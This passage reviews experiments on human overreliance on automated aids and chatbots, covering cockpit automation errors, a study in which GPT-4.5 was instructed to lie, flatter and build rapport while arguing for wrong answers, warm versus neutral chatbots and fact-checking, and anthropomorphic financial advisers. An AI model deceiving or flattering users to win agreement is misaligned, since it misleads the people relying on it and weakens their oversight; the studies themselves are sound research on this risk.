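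Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that the aid stayed silent about six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. She counted an error of omission when a student missed an event because the aid was silent, and an error of commission when a student obeyed a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the same screen showed a gauge or map they knew to be reliable. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction.

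Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. This resembles the hypothetical User B, who missed more of the machine's errors even though their average accuracy looked fine. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

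Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. After the flight, the same pilots said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

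Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students. Students did not make significantly fewer errors when they worked in pairs, when the word "Verify" appeared beside each instruction, or when they were told in training that they must verify. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error obeyed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

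In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained such errors mainly by attention. When an aid already covers part of a job, people attend to that part less, especially if other tasks compete for their attention. This explanation does not depend on the operator liking the machine. They found the problem in both novices and experts, and concluded that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent it.

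### Five conversations with a misleading chatbot

Unlike the cockpit aid, which could only issue instructions, a chatbot can argue for its answer and reply to objections. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps misleading them.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Most of the questions were about physics or probability, and many had counterintuitive answers. One was about what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the water. (It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks.) In a preliminary test, students got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

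Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", spending up to five minutes on each. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Jones and colleagues instructed it to argue for an assigned answer, to lie if that helped, and to build rapport. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations established the adviser's track record: depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two and disagreed in two, so participants could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never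 did.

The first experiment gave this feedback to all 123 students. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question on which the student had been very unsure. Students switched to the adviser's answer 95% of the time if the adviser had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them and 61% if it had been wrong in all of them. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations without feedback, and the rates barely varied with the adviser's record, at 90%, 88% and 89%.

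The conversations also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the first experiment, students' average confidence in their answer to the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share who answered it correctly went from 51% to 47%.

These two experiments might have made persuasion too easy, since people have little reason to defend an answer they barely believe. The third experiment, with 420 students, therefore used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was a case of overreliance. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random and, for about half of the students, replaced the conversations with a bare hint, a single message naming one answer as correct. The figures below show how many students gave up their correct answer.

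| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who received feedback followed the adviser with the good record far more often. Among students who received no feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded nearly half. The researchers estimated that only about 3% of students would have switched by chance. In this group, the always-wrong adviser did slightly better than the always-right one, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

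Feedback that confirmed the adviser's answers also made students more likely to accept its wrong advice. Of the students who had seen the adviser proved right four times, two thirds then gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of when it disagreed, compared with 38% of those who had not received that confirmation. Knowing an adviser's record helps people rely on the better adviser, but it also makes a good adviser's first mistake harder to catch, for instance after an unannounced change of model.

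Much of the chatbot's influence came from conversation. In the third experiment, it persuaded 42% of students by talking to them and 17% by giving only a hint. This difference may help explain why people in Berger and colleagues' analysis so often kept their own answer when an AI wrongly contradicted them. Students who received only a hint kept theirs about as often.

### Following an adviser they rated as unreliable

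After the first experiment, students rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation. The adviser that had always been wrong scored 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues contrast this low rating with how often students took the same adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, which was 61% of the time. The experiment's design makes this result less alarming, though it seems to show that most students followed an adviser they knew was bad.

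Students were very unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The adviser was also no longer always wrong, because it now argued against whatever the student had answered. About half of the students in the experiment had answered incorrectly, so some of those who switched were correcting a mistake. Students also rated the adviser at the end, after learning the answer to the fifth question, so their ratings do not show what they thought of it when they decided to follow it.

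The 21% in the third experiment is a better measure of how often people follow wrong advice from a source they have seen fail. It was not significantly higher than chance, although it came close to significance. People who are confident of their own answer and know that the adviser has been wrong four times mostly resist it. The 61% shows that feedback protects people much less when they have no firm opinion.

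Without feedback, too, people's opinions of an adviser did not match their behavior. In the second experiment, students said that the adviser with the perfect record had made fewer errors than the others, yet they followed all three equally often. The pilots who shut down an engine on evidence they called insufficient showed a similar mismatch. This is another reason to measure what attached users do, as well as how much they say they trust their assistant.

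### Rejecting an error without doubting the source

In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, students switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. They had no feedback, so they must have found the false arguments less convincing. By the fifth conversation, however, they followed both advisers equally.

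Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. It seems that people can reject a bad answer without becoming warier of its source. A user might correct a chatbot on a subject she knows well and later believe it about something she knows nothing about.

How well people told right advice from wrong depended on how confident they were beforehand. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its track record did not determine whether it was right. They estimated how often the AI would persuade people at different levels of confidence. The first two rows below give those estimates. The other two come from a fourth experiment, which compared AI advisers with human ones. The values of d′ (discrimination) and c (readiness to accept) are calculated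 from the percentages and are approximate, because each percentage averages over many people and questions.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser, person 50% confident | 83% | 82% | 0.04 | −0.93 |
| AI adviser, person 90% confident | 77% | 60% | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| AI adviser, fourth experiment | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
| Human adviser, fourth experiment | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.03 |

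People who were only 50% confident could not tell right advice from wrong, and accepted more than four fifths of both. People who were 90% confident did better, mainly because those who had been right were harder to talk out of their answers. But users mostly ask a chatbot about things they don't know. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy on these deliberately tricky questions, where 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

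### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, either GPT-5 or another participant advised adults recruited online, and everyone received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start.

Jones and colleagues describe this result as greater trust in AI than in humans, but that reading is open to question. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge of the questions, and in about half of the conversations they had to argue against the answer they had originally chosen. Their typical message was a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. A stranger who makes false claims, such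 as that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall, will persuade fewer people regardless of how they feel about humans and machines. The experiment does not show that people would believe a chatbot over a doctor or a friend.

In signal detection terms, people were much more willing to accept the AI's advice. They also seem to have been worse at telling its right advice from its wrong advice, although that difference was not statistically significant.

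A good track record made people more likely to take the AI's advice, but not significantly more likely to take a human's. On the fifth question, people switched to the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%. Perhaps people expect a machine to keep performing as it has, or perhaps the human advisers explained even correct answers so badly that they got little credit for them.

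### Flattery and the habit of thinking things through

Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the advisers' tactics in 3,563 conversations, after comparing its labels on a smaller set with those of two human raters. When an AI adviser disagreed with someone, it was more likely to persuade them if it complimented their intelligence or reasoning (odds ratio 1.55). For an adviser that would otherwise persuade 70% of people, that odds ratio corresponds to persuading about 78%.

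Success could have caused the flattery, since an adviser might praise people who are already starting to agree. To reduce that problem, the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message and accounted for how the participant had begun the conversation. Flattery then predicted success even more strongly, with an odds ratio of 2.49, and no other tactic predicted it. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the link may not be causal.

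Other friendly tactics did not share this advantage. Asking about someone's life or hobbies had no reliable link with success, and acknowledging the other person's point before correcting it was linked with failure, perhaps because advisers did so when they met resistance. If flattery does work, it may be for a narrower reason than warmth, such as making people feel clever for agreeing. Flattery is also part of sycophancy, the fault for which OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025.

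Flattery can't be essential to persuasion, because GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still very persuasive.

People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, resisted somewhat better. The questionnaire measured this trait with items such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much." In the first three experiments, people one standard deviation higher on the trait were about four percentage points less likely to give in. This effect was small compared with that of feedback.

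By contrast, participants who reported more study of physics, logic or probability were not measurably harder to persuade on that subject, though they answered questions on it more accurately. The chatbots' arguments were fluent and detailed, and a little knowledge may not help much unless a person is willing to work through the argument and look for the flaw.

### Trust that starts high

People trusted the adviser from the beginning, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to defer to it once it had proved itself. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with. In the first experiment, feedback gradually reduced the always-wrong adviser's success rate in persuading people from 56% to 35% over four conversations, and the half-right adviser's from 77% to 54%. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback,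 the rates did not change systematically. The researchers conclude that people's trust in chatbots starts high and is "lost rather than gained".

Their own data suggest that trust can also grow a little. In the third experiment, the share of people the adviser later misled rose from 38% to 67% with confirmation that it had been right. In a follow-up analysis of the fourth experiment, the AI also became more persuasive after a run of correct answers, though the size and certainty of the gain depended on which first conversations the researchers used for comparison. Trust has more room to grow when people start with a firm opinion of their own.

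This initial trust was reasonable, because the participants got only about half of the questions right on their own, and a chatbot meant to help would usually do better. Many of them had probably used such chatbots before and carried over what they had learned. Some may have been attached to ChatGPT or a similar assistant, which the study did not measure. But they could hardly have formed a bond with this adviser, since conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average. People can therefore rely far too much on a chatbot without being attached to it.

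Jones and colleagues suggest that emotional attachment might make people easier to sway than short experiments indicate, but they neither manipulated attachment nor tested its effect. Their results also can't isolate the effect of warmth, because they gave the AI the same instruction to build rapport in every group. The difference between a conversation and a bare hint combines the effects of argument, fluency and friendliness.

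If attachment adds to overreliance, the effect will be hard to detect when people are unsure of their own answer, because about nine in ten already follow the chatbot. It would be easier to detect when people have reason to doubt the chatbot. In the third experiment, people who knew the right answer accepted the always-wrong adviser's claim 48% of the time without feedback, and 21% of the time once they had seen it fail. A direct test would compare how often attached and unattached users who know the right answer still accept the adviser's claim after seeing it fail.

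In the third experiment, participants who received feedback found the accurate adviser more likeable, but accuracy made no significant difference to how much the others liked the adviser. This fits the view that fondness and trust can both come from a good record.

### Questions that never supply an answer

The feedback in these experiments was immediate, unambiguous and from a source participants had no reason to doubt. Such feedback is rare in everyday life. A person who follows a chatbot's advice on investments or diet may wait years for the result. Someone who uses its advice in a job application and is turned down can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better. Someone who asks whether to forgive her brother will never find out how the other choice would have turned out.

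Attached users who turn to an assistant for comfort are likely to ask it many questions of this last kind. If so, they will often lack the information that made participants warier and might keep trusting a poor adviser for that reason alone. A study that finds more overreliance among attached users would therefore need to check whether they ask about the same things as other users.

People also could not tell from feedback why the adviser was wrong. After the first experiment, those who had talked to the always-wrong adviser thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. Users may likewise report deliberate manipulation as an ordinary error, so a company that relies on their reports could underestimate how serious the problem is.

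The rates of overreliance may have been higher because participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and most were undergraduates at one American university. The adviser was also lying on purpose, whereas most chatbot errors are unintentional. It is unclear in which direction this biases the results, since Jones and colleagues think that AI systems might be even more persuasive when their errors are inadvertent.

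The largest difference from ordinary use is that participants were not allowed to check the chatbot's answers. The researchers told them not to consult Google or textbooks, and dropped those who admitted using outside sources. The results therefore show what people believe when they have only the chatbot and their own knowledge. Outside the laboratory, many could look the answer up, but they may not bother. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which compares a warm chatbot with a neutral one, cites an experiment in which people researched consumer products with an AI search tool. They tended to accept the first answer they received, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low.

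## A warm and a neutral chatbot, with the means to check them

In *The Decision to Verify*, published in May 2026, Mert Yazan, Frederik Situmeang and Suzan Verberne tested whether people check a chatbot's answers when they can. Participants received right and wrong answers from either a warm or a neutral chatbot, with a web search one click away. The experiment concerns warmth, not attachment, because participants answered only six questions in a single session and had no time to form a bond.

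### The same answers in two styles

The 199 participants, recruited online, answered four-option multiple-choice questions. On the same page, a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 displayed its own answer with links to sources. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, without knowing that the researchers had arranged this. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy. They received no feedback between questions, unlike many who dealt with the always-wrong adviser.

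The wrong answers were mistakes that chatbots and websites have made. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, and the wrong one was Asian elephants, from a 2006 study that became more famous. Another asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century, and the wrong one was a mosquito.

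To give both groups the same claims, the researchers sampled the neutral chatbot until they had one right and one wrong answer to each question, both with working links, and had the warm chatbot rewrite them. Every warm version began with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Because the claims were the same, the comparison leaves out any extra errors a model may make after being trained to be warm. Only the first answers were matched exactly, because the chatbot wrote new replies if participants kept chatting, but about 60% of participants did not continue past the first answer.

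A button below the chatbot opened Google's results for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the address of each page they opened, but not what they read there. These records are better evidence than asking people whether they had checked. But most people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical users.

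### More agreement with wrong answers

When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. In a logistic regression, warmth multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 2.05 (the coefficient, 0.72, is the natural logarithm of this factor). The p-value was .030, meaning that if warmth had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3 times in 100.

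Suppose a user would accept a certain wrong answer from the neutral chatbot 50% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 1. With the warm chatbot, the odds become 2.05 to 1, which is a probability of 2.05/3.05, or about 67%. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 80%. These figures are for one particular user and question. Averaged over users and questions as varied as those in the experiment, the rise would be smaller, from 50% to roughly 63%.

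When the chatbot was right, warmth had nearly the same effect, with a coefficient of 0.66 (p = .057). That would raise agreement from 50% to about 66%. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept the chatbot's answers, whether or not they were right.

An example in signal detection terms shows this more clearly. In the researchers' model of all the answers, the odds of agreeing with a right answer were about three times the odds of agreeing with a wrong one. Someone who accepts 50% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would then accept about 75% of its right ones. Applying the two warmth coefficients to that person gives:

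| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75% | 86% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 67% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Readiness to accept, c | −0.34 | −0.75 |

Users' ability to tell good advice from bad hardly changes, but their readiness to accept advice shifts a great deal. The change is almost the same as the one from the hypothetical User A to the attached User B, except that here a friendly manner produces it without any attachment.

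Participants with the warm chatbot were not significantly less accurate when it was wrong (coefficient −0.29, p = .347). Agreement and accuracy can differ because a person who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer still has three options and may pick another wrong one. However, the data are compatible with anything from warmth cutting the odds of a correct answer by more than half to warmth modestly improving them.

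### Whether the effect is specific to errors

The researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement with right and wrong answers alike. The effect was significant only for wrong answers, so they partially accepted their hypothesis and concluded that warmth makes people more likely to agree with a chatbot that is misleading them. But the effect for right answers narrowly missed significance, and these two results don't show that the effects differ. The coefficients differ by only 0.06, and the uncertainty in that difference is about eight times as large. The researchers don't report a proper test of the difference, which would put right and wrong answers into one model and test whether the effect of warmth depends on which kind the person saw.

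In a model fitted to all 1,194 answers together, the effect of warmth on agreement was 0.47 and not significant (p = .077). Of the nine models that include warmth, only the one for agreement with wrong answers gave a significant result. There is therefore suggestive evidence that warmth increases agreement, and weaker evidence that it does so especially when the answer is wrong.

The researchers attribute the effect to uncertainty. They think that when a wrong answer conflicts with what people find elsewhere, as it often does, a warm manner makes people more likely to side with the chatbot. If so, warmth should matter most to people who have seen a conflicting source. The experiment could not test this because the extension did not record the content of the pages participants opened. On more than a third of the questions, participants opened no other page, so any conflict they felt must have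 come from their own knowledge.

The researchers also call the influence of warmth subconscious. They asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and only seven mentioned its warmth. Four of those seven counted it against the chatbot, including one who complained that it was often wrong despite its cheerfulness. But participants did notice the warmth, rating the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for it and the neutral one 4.78. They may have given it some weight and still left it out of a short written answer.

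In those ratings, participants also found the neutral chatbot fairly warm. The experiment therefore compared a friendly chatbot with an effusive one, and a curt chatbot might have produced a larger difference. The statistical models could also hide part of the effect. They adjust for participants' ratings, given after answering, of how difficult each question was for the chatbot. If warmth makes a chatbot seem more capable, this adjustment removes some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

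### People who always check and people who never do

Warmth made no significant difference to whether participants questioned the chatbot further, consulted another AI source or opened an ordinary website. These estimates are even less precise than those for agreement. For ordinary websites, warmth could have done anything from cutting the odds of checking by 90% to tripling them.

Most participants either checked on every question or never checked. Eighty-two people opened at least one source other than an AI tool on all six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so on only some questions. Knowing the person therefore predicted checking very well, and also knowing the question added almost nothing.

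In their written answers, 115 participants said that they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Yet participants were no more likely to open an ordinary website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (coefficient 0.02, p = .922). In *Verification Without Distrust*, 68.0% of survey respondents said that they always verify factual content, but only 41% of the people in this experiment opened an ordinary source every time, even though they had a button for doing so.

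Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check the advice they got. Trust was measured by how reliable and dependable they thought AI chatbots were in general. Each additional standard deviation of trust, a little over one point on a seven-point scale, had a coefficient of −2.72 for opening an ordinary website. That divides the odds by about 15, so a person with a 50% chance of checking would drop to about 6%. The average effect would be smaller because most participants were either very likely or very unlikely to check. In a group where half the people check, the share would fall to roughly 30%.

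People with more trust were also more likely to send the chatbot further messages. The researchers interpret this as using the chatbot to check its own answers. Like warmth, trust increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, so people were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out over all six questions.

The researchers describe this as trust that people already had, but they measured it after the task. Catching the chatbot in several mistakes might have led someone to rate chatbots as less reliable. Checking could therefore have lowered trust, low trust could have led people to check, or both. Only measuring trust before the first question would distinguish these effects.

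If trust does come first, attachment could reduce checking by raising trust. Participants who used chatbots more often trusted them more (a correlation of 0.33), and attachment might also form through long daily use. But people can use chatbots often without becoming attached, and those who trust chatbots have more reason to use them. The experiment did not measure closeness or distress at losing an assistant, so it is unknown whether any of the 63 participants who never checked were attached.

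It is also unclear how stable these habits are. People behaved consistently across six factual questions in one sitting, but that covers only about twenty minutes and one kind of task. They might still treat a recipe differently from a drug dose. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, tested what prompts people to check answers from AI search engines. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge examples whose features the researchers vary. The content of an answer had more effect on whether people checked it than features that made it easy to verify, and people checked more when they doubted the answer. Knor and colleagues conclude that existing doubt matters more than a habit of critical checking.

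The two findings can be reconciled. A person who doubts chatbots in general has a reason to check every answer, which looks like a habit to an observer. The six questions in *The Decision to Verify* were also similar, so people had little reason to check one and skip another. Under either account, user oversight has the same weakness, which is that a person who feels no doubt will not check.

Showing sources may not create that doubt. Knor and colleagues found that cues to verify did not increase checking and that highly credible sources reduced it. Users may take a reputable link as a sign that somebody has already checked the advice.

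### Searching without finding the error

People who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. One reason is that the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily confirm the mistake. When asked which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity, the chatbot sometimes said Venezuela instead of Colombia, and a Wikipedia page supported that answer. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources. Since the chatbot's answer was the first they saw, a single page that repeated it may have been enough to satisfy them.

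The verification results show that searching fails to expose an error that also appears on the web. They provide little evidence about errors that the first reliable page would contradict, such as a chatbot giving the wrong dose of a medicine when the leaflet gives the right one.

The researchers suggest checking one chatbot against another, but their own analysis gives limited support for this advice. Participants who generally used more AI sources were more accurate than those who used fewer. However, participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used more AI sources than their own average. People who use more sources may simply be better at searching or at judging answers. Two chatbots can also agree on the same error if they draw on the same misleading pages.

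People who were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although they did not check more. This suggests that some people judged what they found more skilfully. People who felt familiar with the topic of a question were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, because they agreed with it more.

### Conflicting experiments on warmth

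Other experiments from 2026 do not consistently find that warmth makes people more compliant. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, ran nearly the same test. Their 57 participants had a scripted chat about coffee and heart health with either a friendly assistant, which used emojis and humour, or a scientific one, which used statistics and technical language. One of the assistant's three replies contained an error, but the linked pages gave accurate information. Participants then judged three statements as true or false.

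The two groups did not differ significantly in agreement, accuracy or trust. But with 57 people and one error each, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also compared friendliness with a display of expertise, and people may defer to an expert as readily as to a friend.

Degachi and colleagues report that people opened source pages more often with the friendly assistant. However, two thirds of the participants never clicked on a link, while four opened source pages more than 20 times each. The statistical model assumes much more even counts, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is. The number of different links that people clicked did not depend significantly on the assistant's manner alone.

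*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) conflicts more directly with the same team's first experiment, *The Decision to Verify*. The researchers asked 407 people in Britain whether a fictional city should approve a flood barrier budget that experts had recommended. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but its manner was warm with some participants and neutral with others, and for half of them it tailored its explanations to their work, studies or hobbies.

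Without tailoring, the warm assistant was less persuasive than the neutral one. Confidence in the experts fell by 4.0 points out of 100 after a conversation with the warm assistant and by 11.5 after one with the neutral assistant. With tailoring, warmth made no significant difference to confidence. Warmth did not detectably change decisions either. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, and between 54% and 60% did so in every group.

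The task had no correct answer, so the experiment measured persuasion and reliance but not whether people noticed errors. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent on a serious subject, or that praise made people suspect an attempt to persuade them, but they tested neither explanation.

"Warmth" may also combine traits that have opposite effects on credibility. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, showed 190 people screenshots of chatbot answers about a trip, a recipe and a film. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was agreeable than when it was disagreeable (4.83 compared with 3.81 out of 7), but less credible when it was extraverted than when it was reserved (4.71 compared with 5.34). A chatbot that opens with praise and emojis is both agreeable and extraverted, so its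 effect could depend on which trait stands out. Participants only rated credibility and were not asked to find errors.

Ratings can fail to show that users are scrutinizing advice less. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that a chatbot's warmth affected both trust and closeness, based on more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people, but it did not measure whether people caught mistakes. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured error detection, but tested a confident tone rather than a warm one. Confident wording made people less likely to detect errors in an AI's reasoning (coefficient −0.49), which would lower a detection rate of 50% to about 38%. Their trust and their agreement with the answer did not change significantly.

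Given that result, some of the apparent effect of warmth in *The Decision to Verify* could be due to how confident the warm answers sounded. Enthusiastic wording may sound more certain than neutral wording, and the study did not measure how certain each version seemed.

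## Advice from an AI with a name, a personality or an apparent mind

Besides giving assistants a warm manner, companies make them seem human with names, faces and personalities, and some present them as companions. Reani, He and Bao (2026) mention banking chatbots called Erica and Cora in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*. Much of the research on whether such cues change which advice people take concerns investments. This research is about anthropomorphism, not attachment to an AI, because participants met the adviser only briefly or imagined it.

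### Trust in ability and trust in care

Psychologists distinguish cognitive trust, the judgement that an adviser is able and reliable, from affective trust, the feeling that the adviser cares about you and that you are safe with them. A patient might have cognitive trust in a skilled but distant surgeon, and affective trust in the aunt who drives her to the hospital. The two kinds of trust roughly match the competence and benevolence that Sperber and colleagues require of a reliable informant.

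*How Do Consumers Trust and Accept AI Agents?* proposes that affective trust forms intuitively and lets people simplify their evaluation of an AI agent, while cognitive trust rests on reasoning. If this is right, affective trust poses the greater risk to user oversight. A wrong answer about tax gives a user reason to doubt an assistant's ability, but little reason to think it has stopped caring about her.

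Affective and cognitive trust are hard to separate in practice. They had a correlation of 0.45 in Reani and colleagues' data, and researchers define them differently. Reani and colleagues treat an adviser's apparent goodwill as part of affective trust, whereas *How do consumers perceive virtual agents with behavioral realism?* lists benevolence under cognitive trust.

### A partner, a robo-adviser and "Alex"

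*Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments that Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky published as *The Trusted Partner for financial decision making*. In the first, 301 people in romantic relationships imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a safer fund and a riskier one with higher potential returns. Either their partner or an AI "robo-adviser" then recommended the fund they had not chosen. Participants rated how likely they were to follow this advice and answered questions about both kinds of trust.

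Participants were significantly more willing to switch for their partner than for the AI. Affective and cognitive trust both helped explain the difference, but affective trust predicted willingness to switch much better.

The second experiment, with 298 people, added a robo-adviser with the gender-neutral name "Alex". Participants were about as willing to follow Alex as their own partner, and more willing to follow either than the unnamed AI. Affective trust again accounted for most of the effect. Dolan does not say how large these differences were, and "about as willing" means only that the researchers found no significant difference. If the true gap between Alex and the partner were a quarter of a standard deviation, an experiment with about 100 people per group would fail to detect it more than half the time.

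People may also have good reasons, unrelated to affection, to follow a partner's advice. A partner often knows about the mortgage and the plan to have children, and will be affected by the result of the investment. Participants also rated their trust in the same session as their willingness to follow the advice, so those who had decided to follow it may have described the adviser as more caring to justify the decision.

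Above all, neither fund was the wrong choice, so the experiments measured reliance and could not measure overreliance.

In the last two experiments, with 445 and 376 participants, some people received advice from a partner who had used AI to prepare it. People were as willing to follow this advice as advice from a partner alone, and both kinds of advice were more persuasive than advice from AI alone. The final experiment used descriptions of real funds from the investment company Fidelity, though the money was still imaginary.

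Bank customers behaved similarly in a field experiment. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that they were more likely to follow investment advice from a human adviser working with an AI than from the AI alone, especially when the investment was risky. HEC Paris, lead researcher Cathy Yang's business school, puts the increase at 15.5 percentage points. Customers followed the joint advice more often because the human's involvement made it more emotionally appealing, not because they thought it was better.

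These customers also ended up better off, so their greater reliance was not a failure of oversight. If they had scrutinised the advice more closely and rejected more of it, they would have lost money. But if they accepted it for reasons that had little to do with its quality, they might have accepted worse advice just as readily.

### Whether a name is enough

Reani and colleagues tested the effect of a name in a larger experiment and found almost none. They had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser was called either "David" or "bot#156", had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, and wrote either in a friendly, chatty style or like a machine. Afterwards, participants rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

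On a seven-point scale of human-likeness, "David" scored 3.86 and "bot#156" scored 3.85. Chatty language raised the score by 0.29 points and the photograph by 0.20. None of the three cues, alone or in combination, significantly changed either kind of trust.

It is not clear why "Alex" worked and "David" did not. Hermann and Alberhasky's participants read a short scenario that told them little about the adviser besides its name. The participants who talked with David, by contrast, had a whole conversation to judge it by. *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust* (Hildebrand and Bergner, 2020) found that robo-advisers that hold a conversation produce more affective trust than those that do not. If conversation already makes an adviser seem caring, a name may add little to assistants such as ChatGPT.

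The lack of an effect on trust is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because the cues barely changed how human the adviser seemed. Chatty language, the most effective cue, raised perceived human-likeness by 0.18 standard deviations, and perceived human-likeness had a correlation of 0.59 with affective trust. Even if that whole correlation were causal, chatty language would raise affective trust by only 0.18 × 0.59, or about 0.1 standard deviations. An experiment of this size would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting such an effect.

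The correlation might also run the other way, since people who like an adviser may describe it as more human.

People with more cognitive trust, or confidence in the adviser's ability, thought it less risky to follow the advice. In the researchers' regression analysis, affective trust was associated with slightly higher perceived risk, but this link was no longer significant once they took financial knowledge into account. This does not fit easily with the partner experiments, in which affective trust mattered most. However, a person can think an investment risky and still make it because someone she trusts suggested it.

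Knowledge seems to offer some protection. Among people who said they knew a lot about finance, those who found the adviser more human thought its recommendation riskier. There was no reliable link among people who said they knew little. The difference was small, and people may have misjudged how much they knew.

A label can also affect what people think of an adviser's ability. In an experiment with 285 American adults, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) found that labelling financial advice as coming from an expert was most clearly linked with the belief that its source was knowledgeable. The style of the advice was linked more broadly with how people judged the message and its safety. Trust correlated most strongly with participants' intention to rely on the advice, but that intention does not show whether they would have noticed a mistake in it.

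### A cheerful adviser with worse guidance

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) measured both the quality of the advice and people's trust in the adviser. Both measures are needed to find out whether people trust the wrong adviser. The researchers recruited 64 people at a university and assigned 32 of them to compare two AI personalities, and 31 of those provided valid data. One personality was extroverted, agreeable and open, while the other was conscientious, reserved and more anxious. Both ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

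Each participant played an investor described in a short text, for example a cautious person who wants regular dividends. The adviser first asked about the investor's preferences. The participant then discussed four stocks with it, one at a time, and ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each. Participants did this once with each personality, and the adviser had different instructions each time.

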